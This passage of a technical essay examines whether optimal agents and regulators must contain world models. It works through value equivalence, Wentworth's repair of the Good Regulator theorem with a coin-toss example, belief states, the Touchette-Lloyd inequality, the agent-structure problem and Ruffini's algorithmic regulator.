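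But the agent does not need this information. When q is 0.5, switching from A has a value of 8.2 and staying has a value of 7.4. When q is 0.1, the values are 4.7 and 4.3, so the agent switches in both cases. Replacing the two values with 1 and 0 would remove all information about q from those entries without changing the agent's behavior.

With more states, the gap widens between the information needed to specify a policy and the information needed to specify the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, deterministic policies that depend only on the present state, so specifying one takes at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function gives 20 probabilities for each pair of state and action, of which 19 are free because the 20 must sum to 1. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues,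 2020) gives the general formula (|S| − 1)|S||A| for |S| states and |A| actions. In this example, that is 19 × 20 × 5 = 1,900 real numbers.

| What the mechanism stores | Amount for 20 states and 5 actions |
|---|---|
| One action for all states | About 2.3 bits |
| One action for each state | About 46 bits |
| A value for each state and action | 100 real numbers |
| The full transition function | 1,900 real numbers |

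The argument works even with a very coarse description of the environment, so it does not depend on the unlimited information a real number can hold. If the rewards are fixed and each of the 1,900 free probabilities is either 0.01 or 0.04, there are 2¹⁹⁰⁰ possible environments. Each has at least one optimal policy among the 95 trillion, so some policy must be optimal in more than 2¹⁸⁵³ of them. Nobody could tell from that policy alone which of those environments the agent was in.

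Stored action values narrow down the transition probabilities more, but not enough to determine them. For someone who knows the rewards and the discount factor, each of the 100 values gives one equation for 19 unknown probabilities. That leaves at least 18 undetermined for each pair of state and action, or at least 1,800 in total.

This argument shows only that the policy cannot contain the whole transition function. The policy can still reveal something about that function. For example, if the best action in some state is to go left, going left presumably leads somewhere worthwhile. The 46-bit limit also applies only to policies that depend on the present state alone. A policy that also depends on the agent's history, or on a goal it is given, can contain much more.

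### Planning with a model that mispredicts the next state

Even an agent that chooses its actions by planning with a model may not need an accurate transition function. For example, an agent in a start state with no reward can wait or go. Going always leads to a middle state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. There are two other permanent states, a bad one with no reward and a good one with a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bad, middle and good states have values of 0, 5 and 10, so going has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

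A second model could be correct except that going leads to the bad state or the good state with equal probability. In this model, going is worth 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 10), which is also 4.5. The model assigns every policy its correct value, so an agent that plans with it will find an optimal policy, even though the model gives zero probability to the state that going actually leads to.

Grimm and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 under the name value equivalence. A planner starts with a function that assigns a number to each state and repeatedly updates it. This works like value iteration, except that each update follows a given policy instead of taking the best action. Given a set of policies and a set of functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. So a model only has to be right about what affects these updates.

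How much this leaves open depends on the policies and functions the planner uses. Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, and the policies together try every action in every state. Each further function that is not a combination of earlier ones then lowers the authors' upper limit on the number of undetermined dimensions by 100. With 20 such functions, the limit reaches zero and only the true transition function remains.

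Grimm and colleagues also tested whether ignoring the rest of the environment helps in practice. They collected experience by acting at random, then fitted some models of limited capacity to predict the probabilities of the next state and others to produce correct value updates. The tasks included moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The models fitted to value updates generally led to better policies. In the four rooms and in a simple catching game, their advantage was greatest when model capacity was most limited. When a model cannot capture everything, it therefore seems better to use its capacity for what affects value.

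A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required only that a model give each policy the same value as the real environment does. Many different models can usually meet this condition, even when it covers all policies. They proved that an optimal policy for any such model is also optimal in the environment. The model can be arbitrarily wrong about parts of the state that don't affect value, such as the background of an image. They also argued that MuZero, which learned to play games by planning with a learned model, can be understood as approximately pursuing this equivalence.

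This guarantee still requires correct values for every deterministic policy, of which there are 95 trillion in the 20-state case. Grimm and colleagues argue that without further information none can be left out, because any one of them might be the only optimal policy. But this is required only to be certain in advance that the model will lead to an optimal policy. A model can assign wrong values to many policies and still happen to rank the best one first. The model also only has to be right for the reward function in use, and might fail for another.

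### Finding a policy and running it

The engineer who wrote the heater's two-entry table may have had a model of the room in mind. A defender of models can reply that somebody needed a model to find each of these simple mechanisms.

This reply is mistaken because finding a policy can require a model even when running it does not. Someone might use a map to plan a walk to the station and then write "left, left, right" on a card. Another person can follow the card without seeing the map. The necessity claim is about the mechanism that runs the policy, which here is the person with the card.

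Finding a policy requires information about the environment, since otherwise there would be no reason to prefer one policy to another. But that information can be much less than a model. Trial and error could find the best policy in the two-state example, as it could for the heater, without any estimate of q. If q is 0.5, it takes two attempts on average to reach B for the first time and discover that it gives a reward, whereas estimating q to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes nearly 400. A design can also be borrowed from another machine. As Bechtel notes, Watt's governor used a technology that windmills already had, so the basic idea did not come from a model of the steam engine.

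The reply is stronger as a point about the time and experience needed to find an optimal policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, trying all 95 trillion policies at one per second would take about three million years. Q-learning learns 100 values instead of testing whole policies, but it may still need a lot of experience. An agent with a model can work out the consequences of many policies without trying them. Grimm and colleagues call it "not a particularly contentious statement" that truly general agents should be able to learn a model for fast replanning. One can accept this and still deny that an agent needs a model to carry out an optimal policy.

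The distinction also weakens the practical advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that an engineer should begin by modelling the system. An engineer who needs a doorstop, for example, can test a few wedges without first modelling the door. Virgo and colleagues reject the advice as a general rule, pointing out that researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems, have produced many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model, often by relying on the dynamics of their bodies and surroundings.

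Finding a policy is most clearly separate from running it when someone finds the policy once and the agent then follows it unchanged. If the agent learns its task only after it has started, it may have to find a policy itself, and the information needed to do so must then be in the agent or still available from its surroundings.

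## The claim that limited memory and varied tasks force a model

An agent that learns its task only after the evidence is gone must act on what it remembers. In 2021 John Wentworth used this fact to prove the last and strongest theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. His first two repairs to Conant and Ashby's argument concern only how an optimal regulator's actions depend on its input. The last theorem gives conditions under which the regulator's internal memory must match the posterior.

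In the first stage, the regulator receives evidence X about the state S of some system and keeps only a memory M of that evidence. In the second stage, an input Y, which is independent of X and S, sets the task. The regulator then chooses an action based only on M and Y, and its utility depends on the action, the state and the task.

Wentworth lists four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximize expected utility.
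- Information arrives in more than one step, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can while still acting optimally.
- The later input can select among many tasks. Whenever two pieces of evidence give different posteriors, optimal play differs between them in at least one task.

He concludes that M is then isomorphic to the posterior, which means that two pieces of evidence leave the same memory if and only if they give the same posterior.

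### Three tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either ¼ or ¾, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The state is the coin's bias, and the evidence is three tosses that the regulator watches. Each head triples the odds in favour of ¾ and each tail divides them by three, so only the number of heads matters. Three heads bring the odds to 27 to 1, a posterior probability of 27/28.

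After the tosses, somebody offers the regulator a ticket that pays 1 point if the coin is the ¾ coin and nothing otherwise. The ticket's price, which is the later input, is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. On average, buying gains the posterior minus the price, so the regulator should buy whenever the posterior is higher.

| Heads | Chance of this count | Posterior for the ¾ coin | Price 0.1 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.9 |
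|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/32 | 1/28 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 1 | 9/32 | 1/4 | Buy | Decline | Decline |
| 2 | 9/32 | 3/4 | Buy | Buy | Decline |
| 3 | 7/32 | 27/28 | Buy | Buy | Buy |

If the price were always 0.5, or even odds, the regulator would need to store only whether heads outnumbered tails, which takes 1 bit. With three possible prices, it has to store the number of heads, because no two rows of the table have the same three answers. The number of heads has an entropy of about 1.99 bits. A regulator that stores the whole sequence, such as heads, tails, heads, can also answer optimally every time, but its memory has an entropy of about 2.88 bits.

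| What the memory holds | Entropy | Information about the coin | Optimal at price 0.5 alone | Optimal at all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | No | No |
| Which side came up more often | 1 bit | 0.37 bits | Yes | No |
| Number of heads | 1.99 bits | 0.45 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Full sequence | 2.88 bits | 0.45 bits | Yes | Yes |

The third column gives the mutual information between the memory and the coin. Three tosses provide only 0.45 bits of information about which coin it is, so no memory of them can hold more. Storing the count takes much more than 0.45 bits because the strength of the evidence varies by chance, and the regulator needs that strength to compare the posterior with a price.

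### Varied tasks make the memory determine the posterior

Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming that only one policy is optimal, but a slightly stricter condition on the tasks makes this assumption unnecessary. For any two different posteriors, there must be some task in which no action is optimal under both.

Suppose that two pieces of evidence, x and x′, give different posteriors but leave the same memory. Take a task in which no action is optimal under both posteriors. The regulator has the same information after x as after x′, so it responds to this task in the same way, and that response is suboptimal after at least one of them. A regulator that gave x and x′ different memories could respond optimally to each and would do better on average, provided that x, x′ and the task all have some chance of occurring. An optimal regulator therefore never gives two different posteriors the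 same memory, and anyone who knows how it stores evidence can work out the posterior from its memory.

In the coin example, a regulator that remembers only which side came up more often can't distinguish two heads from three. Averaged over the two cases, the posterior is 27/32, or about 0.84, so its best response at a price of 0.9 is to decline. Declining is correct after two heads, but after three heads it gives up an expected gain of 27/28 − 0.9, or about 0.064 points.

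By this argument, varied tasks force an optimal regulator to keep the information whether or not memory is scarce. A regulator with unlimited storage may record the whole sequence, but it must at least preserve the number of heads.

### Scarce memory removes the surplus

Conversely, a regulator that stored only the posterior could do as well as one that stored all the evidence. In every task, as in Wentworth's one-stage repair, the evidence affects the expected utility of each action only through the posterior.

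Now take any optimal regulator whose memory is a function of the evidence. Because its memory determines the posterior, the entropy of the memory splits into two parts:

H(M) = H(posterior) + H(M | posterior).

Here H(posterior) is the uncertainty, before the evidence arrives, about which posterior will result. No optimal regulator can avoid this part. The other part is surplus, and a regulator with the smallest possible memory has none. Its memory and the posterior are then functions of each other, so they correspond one to one. For the regulator that stores the sequence of tosses, the 2.88 bits consist of 1.99 bits for the number of heads and 0.89 bits for their order, which does not help identify the coin.

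### Relaxing the conditions

If the regulator knew the price before the tosses, it could decide as soon as it saw the results and remember only the decision. At a price of 0.9 it buys with probability 7/32, so this memory has an entropy of 0.76 bits. If the results stayed written on a board, the regulator could read them when the price arrived and would need no memory. This follows Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. So the theorem applies only when the evidence is no longer available when the task arrives.

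With fewer tasks, the regulator can discard more information. If the only prices were 0.5 and 0.9, it could treat no heads and one head alike, which would reduce its memory to 1.49 bits. But adding more prices to the original three would not increase the memory it needs, because it has only four posteriors to distinguish.

The conclusion also depends on exact optimality. With three prices, the best possible regulator gains an average of 0.2 points per offer. A regulator that remembers only which side came up more often does best by always buying at 0.1 and never buying at 0.9. It gains about 0.191 points per offer, or 95% of the maximum. The theorem does not apply to this regulator, although few people would call it a bad one.

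For the same reason, "costly" has a narrow meaning in Wentworth's conditions. The regulator saves memory only when doing so loses no utility. If each bit of memory instead took 0.02 points off the score, the regulator with one bit of memory would score 0.171 after the deduction, compared with 0.160 for the regulator that remembers the count. A real shortage of memory can therefore lead a regulator not to store the posterior.

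### Ties between optimal actions

The condition that "optimal play differs" is ambiguous when several actions are equally good. Suppose the middle price is 0.75 instead of 0.5. After two heads, the ticket is worth exactly its price, so buying and declining are both optimal. After one head, only declining is optimal. The sets of optimal actions differ, but both include declining, so a regulator can treat one head and two heads alike and still be optimal. This reduces its memory to 1.43 bits, but that memory does not determine the posterior. The proof above therefore requires a task in which no single action is optimal under both posteriors. For this pair, any price strictly between ¼ and ¾ provides such a task.

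Ties can also lead a regulator to remember too much. Suppose it can accept the ticket by speaking or by nodding, with the same effect. It could speak after heads, heads, tails and nod after tails, heads, heads. This is optimal, but the regulator must remember the order of the tosses for no benefit. Requiring minimal memory excludes such cases, and Wentworth notes that this requirement could replace his assumption of a unique optimal policy. But it does not help when the middle price is 0.75, because it then selects the regulator that has forgotten the difference.

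### How demanding is the condition on tasks?

For any two different posteriors, there is some task in which the best action under one differs from the best action under the other. *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 essay about which summaries of the world different agents would choose to keep, gives a simple construction. The two posteriors are written as lists of probabilities, p and p′. The task offers two actions, one whose payoffs in each state are proportional to p and one whose payoffs are proportional to p′, with each list of payoffs scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The first action then has the higher expected payoff under p, and the second has the higher expected payoff under p′.

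The lists are (0.75, 0.25) for two heads and about (0.964, 0.036) for three. The first action scores 0.949 points if the coin is the ¾ coin and 0.316 if it is the ¼ coin, while the second scores 0.999 and 0.037. After two heads, the first action averages 0.79 points and the second 0.76. After three heads, the second is better, averaging 0.96 against 0.93. So when the evidence can take only finitely many values, a finite list of tasks is always enough to meet the condition. The theorem does not show whether a particular thermostat or animal faces such a list.

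The essay traces the idea to David Blackwell's theorem about informative signals. Signal A is at least as useful as signal B for every decision problem exactly when B can be produced by processing A, possibly with added noise. A signal that carries more bits about the state than another can still be less useful for some decisions, because they may be the wrong bits.

Statistics has a parallel idea, the sufficient statistic, which is a summary that contains all the information in the data about an unknown quantity. *Sufficient Statistics*, a set of reference notes, defines a necessary statistic as one that can be computed from every sufficient statistic, and a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is both necessary and sufficient. The posterior is minimal sufficient, as *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* explains. So is the number of heads in the coin example. Wentworth's theorem shows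 that if the tasks are varied enough, a memory permits optimal play exactly when it is a sufficient statistic for the state.

### Shah's summary and Wentworth's corrections

Rohin Shah, who summarized AI safety research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, condensed the theorem into three steps. An optimal regulator's memory contains all the information in the evidence that the regulator needs for the task. If every aspect of the system matters for optimal performance, the memory contains everything that the evidence reveals about the system. If the memory also contains no more than the regulator needs, it contains exactly that information.

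Shah's example was a neural network. The training data are the evidence, the trained weights are the memory, and the new images the network must classify are the later input. Without that later input, the weights could store the right answers and contain nothing about the system.

Wentworth had asked for several changes to an earlier version, including one about what the memory contains. Shah had assumed, as in Conant and Ashby's paper, that the system's state is a function of the evidence, so the evidence always reveals the state completely. Wentworth had dropped this assumption, and without it the memory can contain only the information about the state that the evidence provides. In the coin example, learning which coin it is would take 1 bit, but three tosses provide only 0.45 bits on average.

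Another change concerned what information the regulator must remember. Wentworth pointed out that the regulator can forget anything that affects the outcome without affecting the best choice. In the even-odds bet, for example, the regulator wins more often after three heads than after two, but it buys the ticket in both cases. Wentworth therefore suggested requiring that every change in the state change the optimal strategy.

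Taken literally, that condition is still too weak. In the even-odds bet, a regulator that knew which coin was being used would buy for the ¾ coin and decline for the ¼ coin, so every change in the state changes the optimal strategy. Yet 1 bit of memory is enough to act optimally, and that bit does not determine the posterior. The condition has to concern differences between posteriors, as it does in Wentworth's essay, because the regulator is usually uncertain about the state.

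Wentworth also wanted the summary to stress that information arrives in two steps and that the second determines the task. Shah added a sentence about new inputs, and Wentworth accepted the revised summary, though he did not love it. He also cautioned that applying the theorem to a real network takes care, because which parts of the network correspond to the evidence, the memory and the later input varies between designs.

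### What the memory need not be

Later in 2021 Wentworth made a stronger claim about his result. *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, his survey of theorems about what kinds of agents selection for performance would produce, states that the regulator's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model". But the proof shows only which differences in the evidence the memory must preserve, not how the regulator represents or computes anything.

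A regulator that records the exact sequence of the three tosses is optimal, and its memory determines the posterior, but it has not computed the posterior. When the price arrives, the regulator could look up the sequence and the price in a table with 24 entries, each marked "buy" or "decline".

A regulator with minimal memory can't store the verbatim record, but it can still use lookup tables. A table with eight entries can convert each sequence into a number from 0 to 3, and a second table with twelve entries can convert that number and the price into an action. This regulator is optimal and has the smallest possible memory. It never multiplies odds or calculates a probability, and the number 2 in its memory corresponds to a posterior of ¾ only in the sense that we could relabel one as the other.

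The memory could just as well hold decisions. After the tosses, the regulator could work out what it would do at each price and store the list, for example "buy, decline, decline" after one head. There are four possible lists, one for each posterior, so this memory also has an entropy of 1.99 bits and satisfies the theorem. An observer could describe its contents as a belief about the coin or as a set of instructions, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

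*Natural Abstraction* raises a related objection to the claim that the memory stores exactly the posterior. The same memory can be best for systems with different posteriors. If the coins landed heads with probability ⅕ or ⅘ instead of ¼ or ¾, two heads would give a posterior of ⅘ instead of ¾, but the best memory would still be the number of heads. The number 2 alone doesn't determine the posterior. The missing information is in how the agent uses its memory, and a designer could build it in before any evidence arrived. *Natural Abstraction* therefore attributes the posterior to the agent as a whole, provided it can act optimally for every possible utility function.

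That proviso matters because, at prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best answers are the same for the ⅕ and ⅘ coins as for the original pair. The two regulators would have identical memory and behaviour, although their posteriors differ. Someone who examined the whole device could conclude only that the posterior after two heads is between 0.5 and 0.9, though more prices would narrow that range.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which proves a minimum-entropy version of Wentworth's one-stage result, calls such theorems behavioural because they constrain only how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs. The two-stage theorem also constrains the regulator's internal structure, but only because it assumes the regulator has a part through which all the evidence must pass. Wentworth acknowledges this in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, where he writes that we assume the agent's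 parts fit the diagram, and the theorem then justifies calling one of them the model.

The posterior's predictions also depend on what S represents. In the coin example, S determines the chances of future tosses. Someone who knows the biases of the two coins and sees the number 2 in the memory can calculate that the next toss will land heads with probability ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝. But if S were only the present temperature of a room, the memory would need to preserve evidence only about that temperature, not about how heating changes it. A regulator has to retain evidence about a transition function only if S includes the unknown parts of that function and the tasks depend on them.

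### The belief-state theorem

A better-known result also gives the posterior a central place in optimal behaviour. It concerns partially observed Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. Researchers call the posterior over the present state the belief state. After action a and observation o, the new belief state b′ is given by

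b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s. The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

According to the belief-state theorem, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief state. We can show this by working backwards from the last decision. The expected reward of each final action is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief state, so two histories with the same belief state have the same best final action. One step earlier, the belief state also determines the probability of each next observation and the belief state that would follow it, so two histories with the same belief state again have the same best action. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

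This is an existence result. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces it to work by Sondik in 1971 and by Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998, and stresses that it shows how an agent *can* act optimally, not that the agent must have a belief state. The even-odds bet on the coin illustrates the difference. One optimal regulator updates the posterior after every toss. Another watches two tosses and, if they match, bets accordingly without looking at the third. This is also optimal, because after two heads the ¾ coin remains the better bet whatever the third toss shows. In five cases out of eight this regulator never looks at the third toss, so it lacks the data to compute the full posterior.

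The shortcut stops being optimal once the price can be 0.1 or 0.9, because the third toss may then change the right answer. One can also describe this version as a partially observed decision process, with the announced price as one more observation. The belief-state theorem still shows only that storing the posterior is enough. Wentworth's condition on the tasks also implies that no optimal regulator can store less.

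Nayebi extends this kind of necessity to agents that are not exactly optimal. The method uses bets with two options, one of which succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. If the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of success, is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

Suppose the regulator only has to name the coin after the three tosses. With one head or two, the better answer is right with probability ¾, so m is ¼ and the regret is two thirds of w. If the regulator's memory is the same after one head as after two, it gives the same answer, or the same random mixture of answers, in both cases. The better answers are opposite and the two cases are equally likely, so it picks the worse answer half the time on average. Its average regret over these two cases is therefore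 one third, and a regulator with lower average regret must distinguish them in memory.

Merging two heads with three adds no regret in this task and only a little in the ticket example, so low regret rules out the merge only if the agent often faces tests that separate the merged cases by a wide margin. Nayebi proves general bounds of this kind for agents with partial information and finds that low regret on suitable predictive tests requires a memory resembling a belief state. But low regret does not generally reveal the transition function of the hidden states, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length.

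## Whether limits on information and program length force a model

Scarce memory and varied tasks force a regulator's memory to match the posterior only if the regulator is exactly optimal. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a lower bound on the information any controller, whether or not it is optimal, must have about the system to achieve a given level of success. They gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

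### The Touchette-Lloyd inequality

A system starts in state X, the controller takes action C, and the system ends in state X′. The controller's success is the amount of entropy it removes, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). A blind controller chooses its action without any information about X. The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between the action and the starting state, and ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. Conversely, a controller that removes more than ΔH_blind must have at least the difference in information about the system.

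For example, suppose a controller has to set a fair random bit to 0 by flipping it or leaving it alone. A blind controller removes no entropy, since a flipped fair bit is still fair. A controller with a perfect sensor flips the bit whenever it reads 1, which removes the full 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the bit ends up as 1 in exactly those cases, so 0.47 bits of entropy remain. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the reading and the bit's original value.

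| Actions | Sensor | Entropy removed | Best blind result | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, leave | None | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Flip, leave | Wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Flip, leave | Perfect | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Flip, leave, reset to 0 | None | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last row adds an action that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. The controller can now take that action every time and needs no sensor. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller needed information because the earlier actions could only swap the two states, not send both to the same state.

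Some systems become less predictable whatever the controller does, so a controller that acts without observing the system can at best limit how fast uncertainty grows. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a chaotic system in which small differences in position grow at every step. If every available action at least doubles the spread of possible positions, a controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

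### Why it holds, and how loose it can be

The 2004 proof by Touchette and Lloyd sorts the occasions by the action taken. On the occasions when the controller takes action c, it does exactly what a blind controller that always took c would do, starting from the distribution p(x|c). It therefore removes at most ΔH_blind on those occasions, and averaging over all actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.

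Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information between X and C.

The proof also shows why the blind controller may choose its starting distribution. Suppose a dial has 32 settings, including zero. If the controller names the current setting, the dial moves to zero. Otherwise it jumps at random to one of the 31 nonzero settings. At the start, two nonzero settings are equally likely. A controller that sees the dial uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits. Compared with that result, the controller that sees the dial does about 3.5 bits better with only 1 bit of information, which would seem to violate the inequality. But a blind controller that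 started with only one possible setting would add no entropy, and the inequality holds with this baseline of 0.

A controller can use far more information than the minimum the theorem guarantees. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the theorem with a guessing game. A computer picks a five-digit binary string at random, and the player submits another. If they match, the computer's string becomes 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses the fifth reduces the string's entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A player who sees none of the digits can reduce it by at most 1 bit, whatever the starting distribution. An observer could therefore infer only that the first player has at least 1.17 bits of information, although that player has 4.

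### Correlation without prediction

The essay treats mutual information as a stand-in for modelling and suggests it is probably "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a world model. The guessing game shows one reason it is not sufficient. A player who sees the whole string and submits it with every 0 and 1 swapped has 5 bits of information but never changes anything.

The information that a controller uses well may be only a copy of the present state. In the fair-bit example, the controller needs only a wire from the sensor to the flipping mechanism. The same wiring would still be best if flipping worked only some of the time, so the controller's action would carry no information about how often flipping worked, as in the earlier two-state example.

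A controller may also need to reflect facts about the system that the mutual information leaves out. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that tries to bring a quantity to zero by measuring it and subtracting the reading. Suppose the quantity and the sensor's error both follow bell curves with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information. Subtracting the whole reading leaves a remainder as variable as the original quantity, while subtracting half of it removes exactly half a bit of uncertainty. Both controllers have the same mutual information with the system, but only the second is adjusted to how much the quantity varies compared with the sensor's error.

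The claim that mutual information is necessary for a world model is also doubtful if one measures that information in the controller's actions. A planner could store the full transition function for the bit, work out that resetting is the best action, and reset every time. It would have a world model, but its actions would carry no information about the state.

Entropy causes a further problem when a controller has a goal. If the reset action is replaced with one that always sets the bit to 1, a blind controller can remove the whole bit of entropy, so the theorem no longer implies that any controller has information. But a controller that always produces a 0 still has to flip every 1 and leave every 0, which takes a full bit of information. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't repair the theorem. The average gain in utility can't exceed the gain from the best single pair of starting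 state and action, and a blind controller is allowed to start from that state, so the inequality would be true but would never require information.

### Tables too large to store

Limits on program length lead to a different argument for models. Suppose an agent acts for 20 steps and receives one of 10 possible observations at each. A table with an action for every full history of observations has 10²⁰ entries, and the shorter histories add about 11% more. At one bit per entry, the full histories alone would fill 12.5 million terabytes. A one-megabyte program cannot hold such a table, so if it chooses well across all these histories, it must compute its answers. (If the best action depends only on the latest observation, a reactive policy needs just 10 entries and the argument never starts.)

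Few policies have short programs. With two actions, there are 2 to the power 10²⁰ ways to fill in the entries for full histories, but fewer than 2 to the power 8,000,001 programs of a megabyte or less. A short program can succeed only if the right actions follow some pattern it can exploit.

The pattern can come from the environment's rules. The rules of chess fill a few pages, and a short program that searched every line of play would never make a mistake, although it would take impossibly long to choose a move. More generally, because value iteration works for any finite decision process, some optimal policy has a program not much longer than a description of the process. This is a good reason to expect short programs that handle complicated tasks to contain models.

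A program built around a model may not be the shortest one, so this argument is not a proof. If the best action depends only on how many of the 20 observations were even, a program can keep a count from 0 to 20 and ignore everything else. The count replaces the enormous table without predicting any observations. A limit on running time also works against models, since looking up a stored answer is usually faster than searching for one.

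### The agent-like structure problem

It is an open question in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, whether successful behaviour usually comes from a model and a search. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. The page traces the idea within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant.

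John Wentworth took up a more specific version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). He hoped to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, the system becomes larger or more powerful. Wentworth had not proved this, and Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for progress on it.

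In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader suggested a virus as a counterexample. It can make a whole population cough without planning anything, though the reader added that one could argue a planner must have built it. Another commenter argued that a disproof would have to show that nothing resembling the claim is true. The conjecture is qualified with "very likely", so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it.

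In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair asks under what conditions we can infer a system's structure from its behaviour, and whether those conditions occur naturally. For Altair, a system behaves like an agent if it moves events off their default course, and its behaviour is more agent-like the more specific the target it hits. Agent structure refers to the system's internals. A huge lookup table could have the behaviour without the structure, so a limit on program length is a natural condition to try.

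The size of the table and the scarcity of short programs follow from arithmetic, but the claim that a short, successful program probably contains a world model and a search process is still a conjecture. Proving it would require a definition of "search" that applies to arbitrary code, and a probability distribution over programs to give "probably" a meaning.

### Ruffini's algorithmic regulator

Giulio Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* uses such a distribution. It gives a program of L bits a prior probability of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability.

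The paper measures success by complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand zeros have a very low complexity, while a record of a thousand fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to 1,000. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let x be the world's output with the regulator on and y its output with the regulator off. The regulator is good if

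Δ = K(y) − K(x)

is positive, so that switching it on makes the output simpler. As with low entropy, a simple output need not be a desirable one.

The regulator contains a model, in Ruffini's sense, if it shares algorithmic information with the world:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. The regulator does not need to contain a working copy of the world. By this standard, even an on/off thermostat has what Ruffini calls "a very compressed model", which includes the fact that heating raises the temperature.

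Ruffini's main theorem concerns an observer who sees the simple output x and wonders which world and regulator produced it. For any particular pair,

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. The proof starts from the fact that the pair's posterior probability is roughly 2 to the power K(x) − K(W, R). By the definition of M, the exponent equals K(x) − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R). The world prints y when the regulator is off, so K(W) is at least about K(y), and the exponent is at most about M(W:R) − Δ − K(R). Dropping K(R) can only raise the limit, and this gives the theorem.

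If the separate lengths of W and R are held fixed, each extra bit they share doubles the pair's posterior probability. In this sense, success favours pairs that share information. But the theorem describes what an observer should believe, given a prior that favours short programs. It does not show that every good regulator must share information with its world, and it gives no account of how a regulator works. (Nobody can compute K exactly either, so in practice Ruffini proposes compressing the outputs with a standard program such as gzip and comparing their lengths.)

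### A very short regulator

Suppose a machine prints a particular patternless string of 1,000 binary digits, but prints 1,000 zeros if it receives a stop signal at the start. The regulator is a 20-bit program that sends the signal. Given the string's length, the zeros have a complexity of perhaps 10 bits, so Δ is about 990. The information a regulator shares with the world can exceed the regulator's own length only slightly, so M is at most about 20. By Ruffini's theorem, the probability of this pair is at most about C × 2^(−970).

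The regulator nevertheless works perfectly. Its pair is improbable mainly because any particular patternless string of 1,000 digits is improbable, and storing the string in the regulator would not make the pair more probable. In a world that combines the regulator's digits with its own, a regulator could store all 1,000 digits and cancel them one by one. M would then be about 1,000, and the theorem as stated would put no useful limit on the pair's probability. But this regulator is also about 1,000 bits long. Every shared bit has to be stored in the regulator, and the added length lowers the limit as much as the shared information raises it. If one keeps the K(R) that the proof dropped, the limit for both pairs is about C × 2^(−990).

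Ruffini also infers that the probability of M falling short of Δ by k bits or more is at most a constant times 2^(−k). A limit on each pair does not imply this, because there can be a vast number of pairs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ machines like the one above, one for each string, and the same 20-bit regulator stops them all. Each has a posterior probability of 2^(−1000) times some constant, so together they keep a fixed share of the total. Lengthening the strings increases Δ without limit, but M never exceeds about 20 bits and the share does not shrink. So even under Ruffini's own prior, great success does not make it nearly certain that the regulator shares much information with the world.

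A regulator can also share information with a machine without being able to predict anything. If the stop signal were a random 30-digit binary code, the regulator would have to contain the code, and anyone who had the regulator could describe the machine in about 30 fewer bits. This shared information would count as a model under Ruffini's definition, although the code would not help anyone predict any of the machine's 1,000 digits.

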